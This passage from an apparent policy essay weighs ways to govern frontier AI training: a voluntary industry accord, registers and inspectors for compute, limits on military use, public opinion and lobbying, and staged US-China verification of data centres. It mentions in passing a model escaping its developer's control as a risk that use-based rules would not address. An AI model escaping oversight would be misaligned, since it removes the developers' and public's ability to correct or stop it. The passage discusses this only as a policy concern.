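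Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the accord in many ways a positive step, though one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (Londoño 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Self-regulation has advantages. The companies are due to have auditors about three months after signing, while most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start. Companies can also revise a voluntary standard without waiting for Congress, and no official gains the power to close a data centre. In August, however, Londoño criticised another voluntary scheme, the government's unpublished testing framework, for leaving its purpose unclear (Cato Institute, *Cato’s Londoño*).

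Critics object that the companies are still in charge. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, points out that the accord lets them define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), in *the path for federal frontier ai governance*, adds that developers have gone back on earlier safety commitments and calls for mandatory standards set by government. Such rules need not slow an industry much. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judges that China's compulsory registration and testing of models did not dramatically slow innovation there, although those rules mostly do not regulate training.

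A voluntary promise to halt is weakest when a halt is called, because obeying might then require a company to give up its most valuable model, while signing required little. The accord also binds nobody outside the six. It could still help if its auditors learn to read job records and count chips, because a later law could put them to work for the regulator.

### Fears about a ready apparatus

MIRI's draft treaty shows why some people fear state surveillance of computing. Anyone planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to send an international agency all the training code and give its staff supervised access to the data. The agency would have 30 days to respond and could extend that deadline repeatedly, so a university group with a harmless medical model could wait months.

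While a halt is dormant, officials can collect much less information, because preparing for one requires addresses and chip counts more than code. But the register would have to cover more as the threshold falls, and once the threshold drops below a single chip, it would have to include individual workstations. A law could set a floor that officials may not go below without a new legislative vote, but the halt would then eventually stop covering some dangerous training.

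Politicians could also use a ready apparatus for lesser ends, such as punishing a company that criticises them or winning a trade dispute. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June, which relied partly on a rule about foreign military intelligence, shows how far officials will stretch a power they already have. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, warned in August against setting up a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused. It also warned that a public frightened by AI may demand cruder measures if governments have prepared nothing, citing a proposed ban on data centres as an example.

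Lawmakers can reduce both risks by defining the enforcement powers before a crisis. They could make it a crime to use the register for any purpose the law does not list, and require the government to publish every stop order within days. A determined president might ignore these rules, but the courts and the company's staff would then know that the order was unlawful.

Concentrated power is also a danger without the apparatus. IFP notes that a company that automates its own research could end up with models far more capable than any the public can see. Registers and inspectors would let the government see some of what that company is doing, but they would not help anyone who distrusts the government more than the company.

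AI Frontiers replies that rival states can already steal trade secrets, since employees move between companies and post breakthroughs on internal chat, and a foreign service can bribe or coerce insiders. This is only partly reassuring, because a secret that takes effort to steal is worth more than one that inspectors can simply read. A halt makes a leaked training method less valuable to anyone who obeys the halt, but more valuable to a state that plans to cheat.

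### Restraining uses instead

Muhammad Amir, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, rejects even a conditional pause because he thinks knowledge of AI has spread too widely and no government will give up an advantage on the unproven assumption that its rivals are doing the same. He would instead restrain the most dangerous uses by requiring human approval for lethal force and setting up crisis lines between the major powers. Each side benefits from these measures whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other.

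Diplomacy in late 2026 largely followed the course he recommended. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two countries agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. They did not agree to any limit on training.

Amir is probably right about what governments will accept first. But a rule about military decisions does not help if a model escapes its developer's control, since nobody has chosen to use it. Limits on use are also harder to enforce in one respect, because a finished model needs so few chips to run. The largest clusters are still in a fairly small number of buildings, though knowledge may have spread.

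### Public opinion and lobbying

Most Americans polled in 2025 favoured caution on AI. In a Gallup poll that spring, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. Later that year, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, found that 64% wanted superhuman AI to be delayed until it was proven safe or never developed at all. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation.

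Both polls are more than a year old, and neither asked whether people would pay for inspectors or accept a register. Barnett warns that support for caution may fall as people come to rely on AI at work and at home, though he adds that job losses and misuse could increase it. A halt that leaves existing services running would be easier to defend to voters.

The industry can concentrate its money on the few legislators who write the rules. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint as they have lobbied against regulation. One of his examples is Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That is nearly as much as the whole apparatus's annual budget in the low case. Barnett also cites an AI company that apparently paid for an AI-generated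 news site that attacked its critics. Lobbying seems to work. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration took no action against Chinese open models after American technology companies objected.

But the industry is divided. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports that Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei each published a plan that included independent testing and a body led by the United States, though they disagreed about the US government's role. A company can support such tools in general and still oppose a rule that opens its own data centre to inspection, so companies' reactions to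 a particular bill will be better evidence of their position than the letter.

### The 21-country statement

On 22 September, leaders and ministers of 21 countries outside the two leading AI powers, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory tests of frontier models before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They also want UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. These thresholds resemble the trigger of a conditional treaty, except that crossing one would lead to a meeting rather than a halt.

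The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, so the statement covers only a small part of frontier training. The signatories still have some influence over hardware, because the Netherlands is home to the lithography company ASML and Singapore is a centre of the chip trade. These states could register the chips on their own territory and train inspectors without waiting for Washington or Beijing. That would test the methods on real sites and provide experienced staff for a later treaty.

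### Who opens their data centres first?

The United States and China each want proof that the other's enforcement apparatus works before they expose their own sites. An adversary could use a list of data centres to choose targets, and a country that gave an honest list could not take it back if the other country's list turned out to be false.

China has another reason to hesitate, because a complete list would show American prosecutors where many smuggled chips went. The two governments would probably need to agree that nobody may use treaty declarations to enforce export controls, which members of Congress would find hard to accept.

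China also wants the United States to go first in regulating its own companies. Before the September talks, a post by China's state broadcaster, CCTV, laid out two principles. The first was that the two sides should separate genuine security threats from commercial competition. The second was that the United States should show that its rules bind American companies, publish those rules and submit the companies to outside audits. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States has mostly met the second principle. That assessment seems too generous, since the government has not published its testing framework, Illinois will not require audits until 2028, and the companies choose their own auditors under the White House accord.

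The two governments could start with steps that reveal little and then move to more revealing ones.

| Step | What each side reveals | What the other side learns | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Serious accidents | Whether its rival reports bad news | Agreed, but details unsettled |
| Exchange of testing methods | Little, if sensitive details stay out | What its rival considers dangerous | Expected in the new AI dialogue |
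| Lists of the largest data centres | Sites that satellites can mostly find | Whether its rival declares sites honestly | Proposal |
| Joint trials at a purpose-built data centre | How its inspection equipment works | Whether the equipment resists cheating | Idea only |
| Inspectors inside working sites | Floor plans, network plans and lists of runs | Whether real sites match the lists | Proposal |

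Even the incident channel is unfinished. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that public statements left open who would staff it, which incidents would count and what should happen after an alert. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the dialogue to cover how each side tests models before release. Such discussions would help the two governments agree on a trigger, but not find or stop a training run.

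Barnett suggests that the United States and China share the locations of their major data centres. This would be a useful test because each side could compare the other's list with what its own satellites and agents have found. Suppose American intelligence secretly knows of 20 large Chinese sites, and China leaves a random tenth of its sites off the list. The chance that at least one of the 20 is missing is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But if China knows which sites the Americans have found, it can list those and hide others without failing the test, so a matching list would not prove that nothing is hidden.

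The exchange can also proceed in stages. If each side has 300 sites and they trade 30 at a time, a government that catches the other cheating in the first round has revealed only a tenth of its own sites. It makes sense to begin with the sites easiest to see from space, since listing them gives away the least.

Trials at a purpose-built data centre would show whether the inspection equipment works. IFP proposes that CAISI and industry build a fully verifiable data centre for research. If the United States let Chinese engineers try to cheat the meters there, and China let American engineers do the same at a site of its own, both would learn how far to trust the equipment without opening a working data centre to the other.

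Barnett cites START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, as a precedent for inspections between states that deeply distrusted each other. But the treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation, as *If Anyone Builds It* notes, and it entered into force only in 1994. Sufficiently frightened leaders might move much faster, but they would still have to agree on what each inspector could see.

The United States does not need China's agreement to build the domestic part of the apparatus. In *America First*, mtslive asks whether the United States could slow AI progress alone, reasoning that no other country can yet produce a frontier model. A lasting halt by one country seems unlikely, because its lead would shrink every month. Keeping a domestic register and rehearsing a stop order would not reduce that lead. Chinese officials could also watch a drill at one American site before deciding whether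 to open one of their own sites to observers.
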